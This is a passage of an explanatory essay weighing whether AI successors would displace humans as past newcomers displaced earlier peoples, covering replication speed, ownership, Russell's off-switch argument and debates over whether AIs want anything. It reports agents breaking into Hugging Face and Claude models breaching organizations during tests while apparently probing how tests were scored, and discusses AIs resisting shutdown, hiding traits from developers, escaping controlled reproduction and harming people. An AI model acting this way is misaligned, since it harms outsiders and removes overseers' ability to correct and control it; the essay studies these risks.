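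*Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AIs would be like a second, more powerful species and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith likes this as a prompt for the imagination but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He also notes that we get to build AIs, an obvious difference from the approaching aliens they are often compared to.

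### Feature by feature

The table compares machines with the newcomers of the past. The last column is a judgement about each feature taken alone.

| Feature | Past newcomers | Machines | Effect on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in needs | Land, food, water | Land and energy, but not food | Less likely over food, but deprivation is a greater risk |
| Ability to interbreed | Usual between human populations | None | Mixed |
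| Shared disease | Sometimes the largest killer | None | Accidental deaths less likely, deliberate attack easier |
| Speed of reproduction | 25 to 30 years per human generation | Minutes per copy, if there are computers to run it | More likely |
| Dependence on the older group | Often temporary | Almost complete at present | Less likely while it lasts |
| Design, training and ownership | Almost never in the older group's hands | In the older group's hands | Less likely while control lasts |

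Machines do not eat, so they would not compete with humans for game or stored grain. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* raises the hope that this could leave humans a niche on Earth while machines mine the outer planets and collect sunlight in space. But machines would start on Earth, where the same fields could grow food for humans or hold solar panels for machines. Crops typically turn less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into food energy, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity. A landowner who wanted only energy would therefore have a strong reason to replace crops with solar panels.

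Machines' needs differ from ours, which makes a fight over food less likely but makes it easier for them to harm us through indifference. Two human populations in the same valley both need clean water and breathable air, so neither can ruin them without suffering. Machines don't breathe, and oxygen corrodes some of their parts. If they polluted the air or heated the rivers, they might harm us more than themselves.

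Because machines cannot have children with humans, a human population cannot disappear into a machine one by intermarriage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2017 that humans and machines should merge by other means, such as electrodes in the brain. He thought that two species that both wanted to be dominant would otherwise come into conflict. Intermarriage can give two groups a reason to keep the peace, because they come to share relatives. But the abduction of women helped to start the war in Tasmania and may have been one aim of the massacres in Neolithic Germany. Machines would have no such motive, so the inability to intermarry could make violence either more or less likely.

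Disease caused a large share of the deaths in the Americas after 1492, mostly without anyone intending it. Machines don't carry diseases such as smallpox, so a machine transition should avoid that kind of accident. But a machine could release a disease deliberately without the risk of catching it that a human attacker faces. Machines have an equivalent weakness, since a fault in one copy of a program is usually present in all the others. People could use such a fault to stop many copies at once, though a hostile person could also use it to take them over.

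Machines still need people to mine metals, make chips, repair power lines and decide what to build. An AI that killed these people would soon stop running, much as Cortés could not have taken Mexico without his allies. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine AI's dependence on people becoming permanent. According to a summary by the German science news service idw, they think humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information, and the two evolve together as one system.

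Such a partnership would make violence less likely while both sides needed each other. But companies are trying to build robots that can do the work machines now need people for. Settlers in Tasmania had convict labour, so they had little use for Aboriginal Tasmanians. If an AI could similarly use robots instead of people, this protection would weaken, while humans might still depend on the machines for food and electricity.

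### Built, trained and owned

The biggest difference is that humans design, train and own their machine successors. They can inspect the machines before releasing them, choose the most peaceful ones and switch them off, whereas the Danish hunter-gatherers had no such control over the farmers who arrived. Taipei Times (2024) contrasts the chance origin of the human lineage with the deliberate effort to build intelligent machines.

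Russell's 2016 article proposes using this advantage to make machines that want their off switch to work. They would aim to satisfy human values but would be uncertain what those values are, and would learn about them by watching what people choose. Suppose that such a robot thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is:

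0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it first lets a person who knows the answer switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, unless it is certain that the plan is good or people often press the switch by mistake. With these numbers, leaving the switch alone is better only if the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Building a machine that really has this aim is harder, and Ngo thinks that existing tools for shaping AIs' goals are inadequate.

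In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development with animal breeding. They use biologists' most common test of domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Most house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because they choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily, since people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

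Their comparison is a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AIs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that spaniels do too, and people have bred spaniels to be gentle. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because an army could breed AIs to be skilled at killing, as some people have bred dogs to be vicious.

An intelligent AI might also work out which traits its developers reject and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is nearly circular, because an AI needs a selfish aim before it has a reason to hide one. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness, but it does not rule out selfish aims that come from elsewhere, such as a mistake in training. They also accept that deception could lead to other kinds of catastrophe.

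The protection would be weakest if AIs began to copy themselves without permission, as computer viruses do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI safety debates have paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could evolve. Boudry, replying in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that everything depends on who controls reproduction, but thinks AI is further from escaping that control than they suggest. Both sides agree that escaped AIs could be very hard to get rid of. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one of their infectious diseases, smallpox.

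Ownership can also cause conflict. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, planters imported Africans until enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. The enslaved people rebelled in 1791, and the country became independent in 1804 after a bloody war. The comparison with AI is limited, because the planters had not designed the people they enslaved, who had every reason to want freedom from the start. But the revolt shows that a group can own newcomers, profit from them and increase their numbers without being able to control them. If AIs had aims of their own, being owned would give them a grievance that the first farmers in Europe never had.

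### Minutes instead of generations

Software can multiply far faster than any population in the historical record. An AI model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in one byte, would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Going from one copy to 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, would take 33 doublings, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

| What limits growth | Assumed doubling time | Time from 1 to 8 billion |
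|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | 13 minutes | About 7 hours |
| Building chips, data centres and power stations | 1 year | 33 years |
| Human births, with four surviving children per couple | 25 years | 825 years |

The middle row is the most relevant to a machine takeover, because each copy needs a computer to run on. Starting from one copy, a company with room for 100,000 running copies would fill its computers after 17 doublings and then have to build more. But an AI can also spread without new hardware. When a developer replaces an old model with a new one, every computer that ran the old model can run the new one the same day. An AI that gained control of existing computers could spread just as quickly.

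Machines that can be copied quickly would not necessarily evolve quickly. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection needs copies that differ slightly, whereas digital copying is usually almost perfect. Developers or the AIs themselves would have to introduce the differences, and could plan them, which would make the process less like Darwinian evolution and possibly much faster.

The abilities of AI systems are also changing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures each model's *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would increase them about seventeenfold in a year. Since 2019 they had doubled about every 196 days, which is less than fourfold a year. METR's May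 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

These figures have important limits. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and it said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The figures also describe tasks that a system completes only half the time, and completing a programming task is very different from running a power station or governing a country. The measurements make it plausible that AIs' abilities could change greatly within a few years, but they don't show how soon AIs could manage without people.

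Machines could outnumber humans within days and take political control without anyone dying. But if people stopped having children and nobody died early, many of today's babies would still be alive in 80 years. If humanity disappeared within 20 years, the cause would therefore have to be mass killing, deprivation or the conversion of nearly everyone into something else. Neanderthals, by contrast, could have disappeared over thousands of years through slightly lower birth rates.

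A fast shift in power from humans to machines would probably make violence more likely, even if humans survive. A sudden shift worsens the commitment problem, because the declining side may attack while it still can. Laws, taxes and treaties also take years to change, so any arrangements that might keep people fed would have to be in place before they were needed. A very fast shift could occasionally prevent a war if humans lost power so completely that they saw no point in fighting, but they would then have to live on whatever terms the machines allowed.

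### Do machines want anything?

Some critics reject the evolutionary comparison. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has said that AIs will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one into them.

Heylighen (2026) develops this objection in the most detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He writes that a thirsty animal travels to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Living things have goals because they must constantly rebuild their own bodies, and natural selection has eliminated those that did it badly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't maintain themselves and take their goals from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they have no reason to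 compete with humans for resources or to dominate them. He also thinks that they absorb human values from the text they learn from, although that text includes conquerors' own accounts, such as the letters of Cortés, as well as moral teachings.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies to Pinker and LeCun that a machine will try to avoid being switched off even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, because it can't reach its objective, whatever that is, once it is off. Heylighen argues that this reasoning about an ideal goal-seeker does not apply in the real world, where the number of possible outcomes grows so quickly that no computer could work out which actions best serve a goal.

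Heylighen is right that no machine can calculate everything, but an AI could detect that someone is about to switch it off without doing so, just as a chess player can see that losing the queen is usually bad without examining every possible game. His argument is strongest against the idea that every intelligent system must seek power, and much weaker against the possibility that some systems with long tasks will learn to remove obstacles.

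Events in 2026 showed that an AI does not need a survival instinct to go beyond what its developers allow. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). These incidents are evidence that AI systems can harm outsiders while pursuing a task, and that many copies can do so together, but not that any system intended to replace humans.

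A successor without a drive to dominate could still displace people if someone gave it a goal that needed their land. The Scientific American essay on evolution makes the related point that even if AIs have no wish to dominate, some of their owners do, and a company or army could use its machines to achieve that ambition.

### Which cases people remember

The historical cases are also an unrepresentative sample of what happens when two groups meet. Historians want to explain completed replacements, which leave abandoned villages, new languages and sometimes mass graves. Two groups can live side by side for 3,000 years without any single event to explain, so such cases may get less attention.

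Uneven records can greatly distort a count. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of groups met, and one group replaced the other in 100 cases. If researchers know about half of the replacements but only 2 per cent of the other 900 meetings, they have records of 50 replacements and 18 cases of coexistence. Replacement would seem to happen 74 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

Some replacements are missing from the record too. A small band wiped out by another group 40,000 years ago may have left no bones that anyone has found, and archaeologists could not confidently identify the change of population at Bury, near Paris, until they had DNA. Nobody knows how many cases of replacement or coexistence are missing, so we can't correct the count. But the known cases of coexistence show that replacement does not always happen. Wetland people near the Rhine kept much of their ancestry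 for thousands of years after farmers arrived. On a longer timescale, bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and some now live in animals' guts.

The known replacements are also less independent than a list of them suggests. California, Tasmania and much of the Americas were all parts of one European expansion, with similar germs, weapons and ideas about who could own land. Even the Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands came on a European ship. Denmark and Britain likewise lost most of their earlier ancestry to related migrants from the steppe. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

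n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation between historical replacements, and this calculation assumes that every pair is equally correlated, but it shows why adding another colonial massacre provides little new evidence about machines.

The choice of past cases can reverse a prediction about machine successors. Russell has heard people argue that no machine will ever kill millions of humans because none ever has, an argument he thinks hardly deserves a reply. Past machines are poor guides to machine successors because none could plan, persuade people and write its own software. The peoples who replaced others could plan and persuade, but their victims had not built them and could not change the newcomers' goals.
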